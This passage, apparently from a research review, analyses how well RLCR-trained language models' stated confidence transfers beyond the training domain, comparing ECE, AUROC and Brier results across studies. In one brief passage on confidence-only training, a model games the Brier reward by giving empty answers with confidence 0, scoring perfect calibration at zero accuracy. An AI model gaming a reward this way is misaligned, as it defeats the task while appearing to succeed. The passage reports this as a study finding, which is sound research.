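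After training on HotpotQA, RLCR has a clear lead over the classifiers. Its Brier score is 0.06 better, and the 95% margins on the individual Brier scores are at most 0.03. After training on mathematics, its lead is small. The two Brier scores are equal, and the ECE values differ by 0.02, but Damani and colleagues give no margins for ECE.

The last row shows how a model would score if it stated 0.5 on everything, calculated from RLCR's accuracy on each test. Its Brier score would always be 0.25, and its ECE on each test would be the distance between its accuracy and 0.5. The HotpotQA-trained model beats this constant only narrowly on ECE, but more clearly on the Brier score. The mathematics-trained model does worse than the constant on both. Replacing all its confidences with 0.5 would have improved both averages, but removed whatever ability they had to separate right answers from wrong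 ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, cite the fact that ECE can improve without this ability as a reason to judge confidence by how well it selects answers.

After HotpotQA training, average ECE was 0.46 under RLVR and 0.21 under RLCR. A model could achieve most of this reduction by lowering every confidence from about 1 to about 0.5, without recognizing which tasks are hard. That change would still be useful, because a stated confidence of 0.5 misleads readers less than one of 1.0.

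The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little for transfer. When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier penalty with log loss and trained on HotpotQA again, average AUROC was 0.67 and ECE 0.21, almost the same as with the Brier penalty. Average accuracy was lower, at 53.6% compared with 56.2%.

They also repeated the HotpotQA training with two other starting models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These are the averages over the test sets from outside HotpotQA:

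| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 47.8% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B | RLVR | 50.8% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B | RLCR | 49.3% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 62.8% | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 65.5% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 65.6% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Qwen3-8B is the most convincing case. Its average accuracy was 65.6%, so stating the same confidence for every answer would give an average Brier score of 0.656 × 0.344 ≈ 0.23 at best. With RLCR, the model scored 0.17. Its confidence must therefore carry information about which answers are right, which tests are hard, or both.

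The same rows weaken the claim that RLVR increases overconfidence on new tasks. RLVR made average ECE worse in both directions with Qwen2.5-7B, but it made no difference with OLMo-2-7B and changed average ECE by 0.01 with Qwen3-8B. Almost all the evidence for the claim therefore comes from one starting model, although RLVR did not correct this overconfidence in any case.

### Results on each test

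The averages hide large differences between tests. The next table gives the results for the HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B, ordered by RLCR's ECE.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | Base ECE | RLVR ECE | Log-loss classifier ECE | Squared-error classifier ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
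| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

RLCR has the lowest ECE outright only on TriviaQA. It ties for the lowest on GPQA, and at least one alternative has a lower ECE on every other test. On MATH-500, that alternative is a linear probe of the RLVR model's internal activations, with an ECE of 0.15. RLCR has the lowest average ECE because its worst result is 0.34, while every alternative that Damani and colleagues tried exceeds 0.6 on at least one test. For a developer who doesn't know what users will ask, avoiding such high errors probably matters more than having the lowest ECE on the most tests.

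The excellent calibration result on TriviaQA is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the model's accuracy there (60.8%) is close to its accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%). If the model had kept its average stated confidence from HotpotQA, it would have been close to calibrated on TriviaQA anyway. Its AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA (95% margin ±0.03) is better evidence, because a fixed level of confidence could not produce it.

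### Overconfidence on an easy test

The RLVR model's ECE depends on almost nothing but the difficulty of the test. A model that always states 1.0 is off by 0 on each right answer and by 1 on each wrong one, so its ECE and its Brier score both equal its error rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{Brier} = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

This formula reproduces the RLVR model's ECE on all six tests to within rounding. It gives 0.88 on SimpleQA, where the model is right 12.4% of the time, 0.61 on MATH-500 (38.6% right), and 0.09 on CommonsenseQA (90.8% right). The ECE on CommonsenseQA is therefore low only because the questions were easy for the model. The RLVR model would appear well calibrated on a benchmark made up only of easy sets, but adding one hard set would change that result.

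The base model's ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA is mostly the same coincidence. Its accuracy there is 88.6%, so its average confidence must be about 0.89. On SimpleQA, its accuracy is 13.5% and its ECE is 0.81, which implies an average confidence of about 0.95. It states roughly 0.9 everywhere, which happens to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA. But unlike the RLVR model, it ranks its CommonsenseQA answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62.

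The squared-error classifier has an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, but much of that success is a coincidence. On GSM8K its ECE is 0.63, although 80.1% of the answers it judges are right, so its average confidence there must be only about 0.17. A classifier with such low confidence in mostly correct arithmetic is likely to do well on SimpleQA, where nearly every answer is wrong.

### How far the level moves between tests

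The same reasoning shows how much an RLCR model adjusts its confidence from one test to another. Damani and colleagues don't list average confidence, but it can be calculated from accuracy and ECE if the model errs in the same direction in every bin. Average confidence is accuracy plus ECE if every bin is overconfident, and accuracy minus ECE if every bin is underconfident.

The mathematics-trained model has an accuracy of 0.12 and an ECE of 0.54 on SimpleQA. With so few right answers, the calibration error must be mostly overconfidence, so the model's average confidence is about 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy is 0.90 and its ECE is 0.34. There the calibration error must be mostly underconfidence, so its average confidence is about 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56.

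The Brier scores offer a check. If a model with accuracy $p$ stated its average confidence $\bar{c}$ on every question, its Brier score would be

$$p(1-p) + (\bar{c}-p)^2$$

For SimpleQA, the calculation gives 0.106 + 0.292 ≈ 0.40, compared with a reported score of 0.43. For CommonsenseQA, it gives 0.089 + 0.116 ≈ 0.20, compared with a reported 0.21. Small differences are expected because uninformative variation in confidence raises the Brier score, while variation that separates right answers from wrong ones can lower it. The table applies the calculation to both RLCR models. GSM8K is in-domain for the mathematics-trained model.

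| RLCR model trained on | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | Brier if constant | Brier reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics | CommonsenseQA | 90.1% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 89.6% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
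| HotpotQA | GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The assumption about the direction of the errors is unlikely to be far wrong. Average confidence on SimpleQA could be as low as 0.42 only if every right answer had a confidence of 0 and every wrong answer had a higher one. AUROC would then be 0, but the reported value is 0.52. On the tests with accuracy near one half, errors can go in both directions, so the calculation would be unreliable there.

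The mathematics-trained model appears to be slightly more confident on the test where it is nearly always wrong than on the one where it is nearly always right. It is also much less confident on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, although its accuracy on the two is almost identical. Its confidence level therefore doesn't follow its accuracy once the subject changes.

The HotpotQA-trained model's confidence changes in the right direction across tests, but not by enough. Between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rises by 79 points and its implied average confidence by about 15. Its ECE of 0.03 on the HotpotQA test implies an average confidence between 0.59 and 0.65, and its average stays near this range on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. Among the tests where average confidence can be worked out, it is substantially lower only on SimpleQA.

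When Damani and colleagues pooled the six tests, the model's stated confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than staying at 0.6, and answers with higher confidence were right more often. But the RLVR model's answers at 0.8 to 0.9 were right only about 30% of the time.

The RLCR model adjusts its confidence better within HotpotQA. Its training questions were harder than the ordinary test questions because Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of them. On held-out questions modified in the same way, the model was right 44.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.08, so its average confidence was at most about 0.52. Its confidence was appropriately higher on the ordinary test, where both paragraphs are present.

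Differences in grading might explain some of the HotpotQA model's caution on CommonsenseQA, but they can't be the main explanation. The HotpotQA model was trained with exact-match grading, so it may have learned to state lower confidence because the grader rejects some correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, another language model judged the answers and could accept different wording, so that lower confidence would look like underconfidence. But the mathematics-trained model is even more cautious on CommonsenseQA, and Damani and colleagues had limited its training problems to numerical answers to make grading nearly perfect.

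Damani and colleagues also checked the level of stated confidence without using known answers. They sampled several responses to the same question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. A model that gives "Paris" 0.7 in some responses and "Lyon" 0.6 in others is overconfident whichever is correct. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On the unfamiliar tests they exceeded 1, but by much less than the RLVR model's totals did.

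### How well the ranking carries over

Ranking within a test carries over to new subjects better, at least after HotpotQA training. The HotpotQA model's AUROC is between 0.72 and 0.74 on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K, compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA it is 0.60 with a margin of 0.02, which is low but clearly above chance. On GPQA it is 0.55 with a margin of 0.05, so the ranking there may be no better than chance.

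After mathematics training, the ranking transfers less well:

| Test | Base AUROC | RLCR AUROC, with 95% margin | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.62 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | 0.50 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.54 |

Training did not improve how well the base model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on CommonsenseQA, and it barely improved this on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the trained model's confidence is far too high overall and hardly distinguishes the few right answers from the many wrong ones. Subtracting a constant from its confidences would fix only the first problem.

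Wang and colleagues independently tested transfer from mathematics to other domains. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on a different collection of mathematics problems and tested it on eight mathematical sets and eight general ones, which included HotpotQA, TriviaQA and several other collections of factual questions. ECE was 0.14 and AUROC 0.82 on the mathematical sets, compared with 0.31 and 0.69 on the general ones. The Brier score on the general sets was also 0.31, so this model too did worse outside its domain than if it had always stated a confidence of 0.5, which would have scored 0.25.

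Compared with the base model, RLCR raised AUROC by 0.10 on mathematics but by only 0.04 on the general sets, from 0.66 to 0.69. It lowered ECE by 0.20 on mathematics and by 0.16 on the general sets. Most of the ECE improvement therefore transferred, but only about a third of the AUROC improvement did.

Lower ECE on unfamiliar tests does not necessarily contradict the idea that ranking transfers better than level, because a model that starts out far too confident can lower its ECE by becoming less confident about everything. Damani and colleagues' models and Wang and colleagues' model all do this, but they mostly fail to adjust their confidence to the difficulty of each new task. Ranking transfers better than this adjustment but less reliably than the overall drop in confidence, since it transfers well from HotpotQA and only partly from mathematics.

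Wang and colleagues also measured the adjustment directly by correlating average confidence with accuracy across test sets. For RLCR, the correlation was 0.77 over the eight mathematical sets and 0.51 over the eight general ones. The second correlation suggests that the model tends to be more confident on easier tests, a better result than the two-test comparison above. But with only eight points, a conventional 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so this is weak evidence either way.

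### Accuracy on unfamiliar questions

A calibration reward could also affect how many unfamiliar questions the model gets right. After HotpotQA training, RLCR was right on 56.2% of answers on average and RLVR on 53.9%. Almost all of this gain comes from the two mathematics sets:

| Test | RLVR, with 95% margin | RLCR, with 95% margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% ± 2.1 | 86.3% ± 1.75 | +6.2 |
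| MATH-500 | 38.6% ± 4.2 | 45.4% ± 4.5 | +6.8 |
| GPQA | 39.5% ± 4.6 | 41.5% ± 4.7 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% ± 1.6 | 91.3% ± 1.6 | +0.5 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% ± 1.0 | 12.1% ± 1.0 | −0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% ± 2.1 | 60.8% ± 2.1 | −1.4 |

On the other four sets, the average difference is 0.2 points, and each individual difference could be due to chance. RLCR did better than RLVR on the two mathematics sets for different reasons. On GSM8K, both improved on the base model's 73.5%, but RLCR improved more. On MATH-500, RLCR stayed near the base model's 46.8%, while RLVR fell well below it.

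After mathematics training, the order is reversed, and RLCR averaged 50.9% to RLVR's 52.5%. If the reported margins are treated as independent, this 1.6-point difference has a margin of about 1.8 points, so the averages alone don't show that RLCR did worse. The results on two individual tests are more worrying. On SimpleQA, RLCR was right 12.0% of the time and RLVR 15.2%, with margins of about one point each. On GPQA, RLCR scored 43.3% and RLVR 50.0%, but with margins of nearly five points. RLCR did better on TriviaQA, with 61.0% to RLVR's 58.3%.

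These margins reflect only the choice of test questions. They leave out how much retraining the model would change the result, which seems to matter more. Rodriguez and Rohrbach followed Damani and colleagues' procedure for mathematics, with the same starting model and five sets, and RLCR came out 7.1 points ahead of RLVR.

| Source | Model and training task | RLVR | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
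| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | +2.3 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 50.8% | 49.3% | −1.5 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 65.5% | 65.6% | +0.1 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | −1.6 |
| Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.5% | 56.6% | +7.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 43.9% | 44.0% | +0.1 |

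(Rodriguez and Rohrbach also give averages for HotpotQA training, but these are identical to the originals and may not come from a new run, so the table leaves them out.)

The 2.3-point gain after HotpotQA training did not recur with other models (second and third rows). The fourth and fifth rows differ by almost nine points, although they nominally describe the same experiment. These results suggest that RLCR has no consistent effect on out-of-domain accuracy.

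### A loss of accuracy after a supervised warm-up

One variant of RLCR lost accuracy outside its training domain. Before the reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate written examples. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, analyze the uncertainty in the base model's solutions to 500 problems, with the aim of making the analyses more specific. On unfamiliar tests, this variant had the best calibration of all the mathematics-trained models, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.66. However, its average accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the base model.

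Accuracy fell most on the two multiple-choice tests. Compared with plain RLCR, it fell from 90.1% to 77.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 43.3% to 32.6% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was already low, it fell by 0.6 points.

After long training on problems whose answers were all numbers, the model often worked out the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. It had apparently learned that the final answer should be a number. Damani and colleagues had first suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which further training destroys abilities a model had before, but they found this more superficial problem when they read the responses.

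Damani and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer space when the question is not mathematical. Average accuracy rose to 49.8% without further training. (The table's caption gives 48%, but the table and the text both give 49.8%.) The instruction recovered about six of the seven points that separated this variant from plain RLCR. They think the remaining 1.1 points may be real forgetting, although a gap that small could be chance.

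Rodriguez and Rohrbach saw a drop of similar size in their runs. Their mathematics-trained RLCR model answered 50.0% of the unfamiliar questions correctly with the warm-up and 56.6% without it. They found that the model did as well or better overall without the warm-up, and they left it out of the other methods they compared.

The corrected prompt also reduced the variant's calibration advantage. Average ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, only slightly above plain RLCR's 0.60. One likely reason is that a stray number is easy to recognize as a wrong answer to a question about everyday life, so the model could get a good AUROC by giving such answers low confidence. Once the prompt prevented many of these mistakes, the remaining errors were harder to tell from right answers.

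## Which parts of the training make confidence transfer

RLCR differs in several ways from the methods it outperforms, so its average scores don't show which difference matters. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why its confidence carries over better to new tasks. First, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, which lets it reflect before it states a number. Second, its confidence must adapt to a policy that improves throughout training, which may teach it something more robust than predicting the results of a finished model would. Third, one network both solves the problem and judges the solution, so the judgement can draw on the internal representations that produced the answer. Damani and colleagues directly tested only the first, so evidence on the other two has to come from comparisons made for other purposes.

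### With and without the written analysis

Damani and colleagues ran the finished RLCR and RLVR models from the HotpotQA experiment, each with and without the analysis. They gave the RLVR model the same long prompt that RLCR uses. They told the RLCR model to skip any reasoning about uncertainty and state its confidence right after its answer.

| Model | HotpotQA tokens | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar tests: accuracy | Tokens | Brier | ECE |
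|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 300 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 56.5% | 179 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 52.6% | 221 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 142 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the calibration reward. On unfamiliar tests, it lowers ECE by 0.20 when neither model writes an analysis and by 0.18 when both do. Writing the analysis lowers ECE by 0.07 for the RLVR model and 0.05 for the RLCR model. It also makes RLCR's responses about two-thirds longer on the unfamiliar tests and more than twice as long on HotpotQA, but has almost no effect on accuracy.

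The analysis looks more valuable when measured by Brier score. On unfamiliar tests, the RLCR model scores 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it, which is no better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 0.5 on every answer. In both models, the analysis improves the Brier score by 0.02 on HotpotQA and by 0.05 on unfamiliar tests, so it seems to help more away from the training task. Damani and colleagues don't report AUROC for the two altered versions, so it is unclear whether the analysis improves the ranking of answers or only the level of confidence.

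This experiment changes the prompt of a trained model, not its training. The RLCR model learned to state its confidence after an analysis, so some of the drop in performance without the analysis may come from the unfamiliar format. The analysis may also have helped the model learn during training, and that benefit would remain even when the prompt forbids the analysis.

Two other studies trained models without written reasoning about confidence, though both measured the effect only on the kinds of question they had trained on. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes a method that computes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. In a single run on mathematics, leaving the written reasoning out of training barely changed ECE (from 0.094 to 0.096), but AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 and accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models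 Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used a Brier reward to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis is true. The version that reasoned first did slightly worse than the version that stated a number immediately. However, their model judges a hypothesis from evidence in the prompt and never has to find a flaw in its own solution.

### Whether the analysis contains useful information

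A model's written reasoning doesn't always influence what it writes next, so the analysis might serve no purpose. To check, Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to predict whether answers to the modified HotpotQA questions were right. At each size, one classifier read the RLVR model's responses and another read the RLCR model's responses, including the analysis but not the stated confidence.

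The classifiers that read RLCR responses had better Brier scores and lower ECE at the two smaller sizes, but the two kinds of classifier performed about equally at 7B. Damani and colleagues infer that a small classifier needs information spelled out in the analysis, while a large one can work it out from the solution alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis, because the two models' responses also differ in other ways. RLCR may also have changed the reasoning before the answer, as in the Jerlov example, where the model remarks that it would need to look up the winner. A small classifier could benefit from such remarks without using the analysis. Deleting the analysis from the same RLCR responses would have been a cleaner test.

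The result at 7B also seems to conflict with the prompt experiment, in which a 7B model benefited from writing an analysis. The two results are compatible if the solution already contains the information but a model needs training to extract it. The 7B classifier had that training, whereas the RLCR model had never stated a confidence without an analysis. The classifiers were also tested only on the training task, where the analysis makes the least difference to the Brier score.

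Another experiment suggests that stated confidence depends more on the solution than on the wording of any particular analysis. For each question, Damani and colleagues sampled 16 analyses of one fixed solution and compared the spread of the stated confidences with the spread over 16 complete responses. The confidences varied noticeably less when the solution was fixed. The analysis may still matter, since all 16 analyses could have identified the same weakness.

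### Training confidence after the answers

Earlier methods used a calibration reward alone, with no reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues adapted this confidence-only training by starting from their RLVR model, which had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. When they applied the Brier reward to the whole response, the model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero on HotpotQA and on all the unfamiliar tests, so its calibration was perfect.

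A masked version applies the reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. This removes the direct pressure on the answer, and accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%. The table compares the masked version with RLCR and three other methods.

| Method | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar tests: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier reward on analysis and confidence only | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
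| Separate classifier (log loss) | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe of the RLVR model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Abstention reward | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The masked version seems to have learned little more than its average success rate on HotpotQA. Its AUROC there is close to chance, and its Brier score of 0.24 is the same as it would get by always stating a confidence of 0.62. If the RLVR model had stated 0.62 on every unfamiliar question, its average ECE would have been about 0.24, almost the same as the masked version's 0.25.

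RLCR starts from the base model, while the masked version starts from an RLVR model that already states nearly 100% confidence on everything. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same question, so it gets little signal for improving confidence if they all state the same one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that confidence transfers only if the model learns it together with the answers. Damani and colleagues mention that RLVR may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied, and that learning accuracy and calibration together may provide signals that reinforce each other. Running full RLCR from the same RLVR model would help separate these explanations, but they don't report such a run.

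The comparison is evidence against a simple version of the shared-representations explanation, in which using one network for answers and confidence is enough to make confidence transfer better. The masked version uses one network for both, but its confidence transferred no better than a separate classifier's. The linear probe, which uses the RLVR model's internal activations directly, did worse than either. RLCR might still create more useful representations by training both abilities together. Probing the RLCR model's activations could test this.

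The moving-target explanation has even less evidence. Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics, tested on SimpleQA, and compared stated confidence with the estimates of a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during reinforcement learning. The critic's estimates generalized less well, even though a critic also has to keep up with an improving policy. Following a moving target is apparently not enough to make confidence transfer either, but this is one comparison on one test.

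### A reward for abstaining

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". This is the exam with a threshold of 0.5, whereas the RLCR reward averages over all thresholds. The model started from the same base model as RLCR and learned to answer and abstain at the same time, so it avoids the masked version's problem with the starting point. At test time, they instructed it in the prompt never to abstain, so every answer would have a confidence to score.

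Its ECE on unfamiliar tests was 0.35, better than RLVR's 0.46 but far worse than RLCR's 0.21. This comparison doesn't isolate joint training either, because the model isn't trained to express graded confidence. It should answer whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%, and it gets no reward for distinguishing the two cases. Damani and colleagues add that once a model abstains on hard questions, it can no longer learn from them.

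The abstention model ranked its HotpotQA answers better than the masked version did (AUROC 0.61 vs. 0.53), although it had never been trained to state a number. Its worse ECE may therefore be due more to a lack of training with the confidence scale than to a lack of information about which answers are right.

### HotpotQA compared with mathematics

The choice of training questions may matter as much as the method. Damani and colleagues' two main RLCR models have accuracies within two points of each other on each of the four tests that lie outside both models' training domains. Differences in their confidence on these tests therefore can't come from one model answering many more questions correctly.

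| Test | AUROC after HotpotQA | AUROC after mathematics | ECE after HotpotQA | ECE after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Training on HotpotQA gives a higher AUROC than training on mathematics on three tests, and the margins of error can't easily explain the differences. Training on mathematics gives a slightly higher AUROC on GPQA, but that difference could be chance.

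The HotpotQA-trained model also ranks its answers to mathematics problems better than the mathematics-trained model does. Its AUROC is 0.74 compared with 0.63 on GSM8K, and 0.72 compared with 0.67 on MATH-500, although the MATH-500 gap is within the margins. The mathematics-trained model's ranking was already weak on one of its own tests, so the change of subject doesn't fully explain its weak ranking in other subjects.

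Confidence probably transfers partly because two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions lack one or both key paragraphs, which gives the model visible reasons for doubt. In one example, the model has to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which is not in any of the paragraphs. The RLCR model answers "French" based on his French and Italian films, notes in its analysis that it has no direct information, and states a confidence of 0.4. When both key paragraphs are missing, the model has to rely on memory or guess, as it does on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

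The mathematics analyses were more generic. One problem asks how many different films five friends saw, and the RLCR model answers 71 instead of 63 because it doesn't subtract the films that smaller groups watched together. Its analysis first describes the approach as reasonable, then discusses a possible ambiguity in the wording. A model that can't find its own mistakes has little basis for deciding which answers should get lower confidence.

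But the two training runs differ in too many other ways to identify the cause:

- The HotpotQA run used the long prompt with detailed guidelines for the analysis, and the mathematics run used a short one. Damani and colleagues found no additional benefit from the long prompt on mathematics.
- The learning rate was five times higher for mathematics.
- The HotpotQA run had 20,000 questions and a limit of 1,536 tokens per response, compared with 15,000 questions and 4,096 tokens.
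- HotpotQA answers had to match the known answer exactly, while a program that recognizes equivalent expressions graded the mathematics.

The subjects of the tests also favour HotpotQA, since SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask for short factual answers and mathematics problems don't.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR on both kinds of training data with Qwen2.5-7B and found a much smaller difference. Average AUROC on unfamiliar tests was 0.57 after HotpotQA and 0.54 after mathematics, and ECE was 0.20 in both cases. The two models' test sets differed, so even this small difference is hard to interpret. Both Brier scores (0.27 and 0.28) were worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. The strong ranking that Damani and colleagues obtained from HotpotQA may therefore depend on details of their run.

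*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* provides a better-matched comparison between mathematics and programming. Its RLCR models all started from Qwen3-8B and used the same learning rate, with three runs for each subject.

| RLCR trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.831 | 0.159 |
| Code | Mathematics | 0.815 | 0.170 |
| Code | Code | 0.815 | 0.075 |
| Mathematics | Code | 0.792 | 0.228 |

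The ranking transferred almost completely in both directions. The level transferred well from code to mathematics, but training on mathematics left ECE on code three times as high as training on code did. Some of the improvement in ranking comes from reinforcement learning in general. Training on code with GRPO and no calibration reward raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.644 to 0.734.

Wang and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, also built on Qwen3-8B, gained much less AUROC on general question sets than on mathematics. Confidence learned on mathematics may carry over better to programming, which also requires long chains of checkable steps, than to factual recall. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies used different training data and prompts. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports separate models trained on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and tested on the other two.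 Even among these question-answering sets, performance varied with the pair of training and test sets.

### Training on several subjects at once

Damani and colleagues recommend more diverse training data to improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks and to stop models from writing stray numbers as answers. Lee and Lee name their narrow training data as a limitation. Neither group tests whether more diverse data helps. No published study appears to have used a calibration reward to train one model on a mixture of subjects and another on a single subject, then compared them on a subject outside the mixture.

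One reason to expect a benefit from training on several subjects is that the RLCR reward is higher when confidence varies with the chance of being right. Suppose that half the training questions are as hard for the model as SimpleQA (12% right) and half are as easy as CommonsenseQA (91% right). A model that states a confidence of 0.12 on the first half and 0.91 on the second earns an average reward of about 0.42, compared with 0.27 if it states 0.515 throughout. Training on a single subject can't reward the model for adjusting its confidence between subjects in this way.

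The model could earn that extra reward by learning a narrow rule, such as that multiple-choice questions are easy and obscure names are hard, which would fail on a third subject. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for linear probes, which are much simpler than a model trained by reinforcement learning. Probes trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K generally gave the most reliable confidence on related tests such as SimpleQA and MATH. On MMLU and GPQA, two broad exam-style tests, training on both datasets helped with some models but not others.

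Other studies of varied training are less closely related to calibration rewards. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate calibrator for AI agents. After pretraining on other agent tasks, the calibrator had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained directly on GAIA. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the format of the task instead of the subject. The model either rates its confidence in a single answer or compares its confidence in two questions. On unfamiliar data, models fine-tuned on both formats did better than models fine-tuned on one, by 0.03 in AUROC and 0.04 in ECE.

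*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs (2026)* uses reinforcement learning, and its results stayed strong when the training dataset changed. However, the training aims to match the model's expressed confidence to its intrinsic confidence, which can be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

Igoe and colleagues come closest to multi-domain training with a calibration reward. They trained their model on three areas of biology: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and associations between genetic variants and human traits. But they tested the reinforcement-learned versions only on those same areas. To test transfer, they trained a classifier version on two areas and tested it on the third. It retained 70% of the full classifier's performance on the Brier score for drug effects but only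 26% for genetic associations.

They found that calibration transferred but discrimination did not. RLCR usually shows the opposite pattern, with the ranking carrying over better than the overall level of confidence. Much of the difference is probably due to their benchmark, in which half the hypotheses in every area are true. A classifier that keeps its average probability near 0.5 therefore has the right overall level even in an area it has never seen. Testing whether diverse training teaches a model to adjust its confidence would require subjects on which the model's success rate differs.

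## Other ways of rewarding confidence, and what each reports

RLCR adds the reward for correctness to the Brier penalty and applies the sum to the whole response. Other researchers have changed what the confidence reward measures, which words it applies to, or when the model states its confidence. Several also trained RLCR models for comparison, and their results show more fully than Damani and colleagues' own how much RLCR reduces accuracy.

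### Rewarding confidence alone

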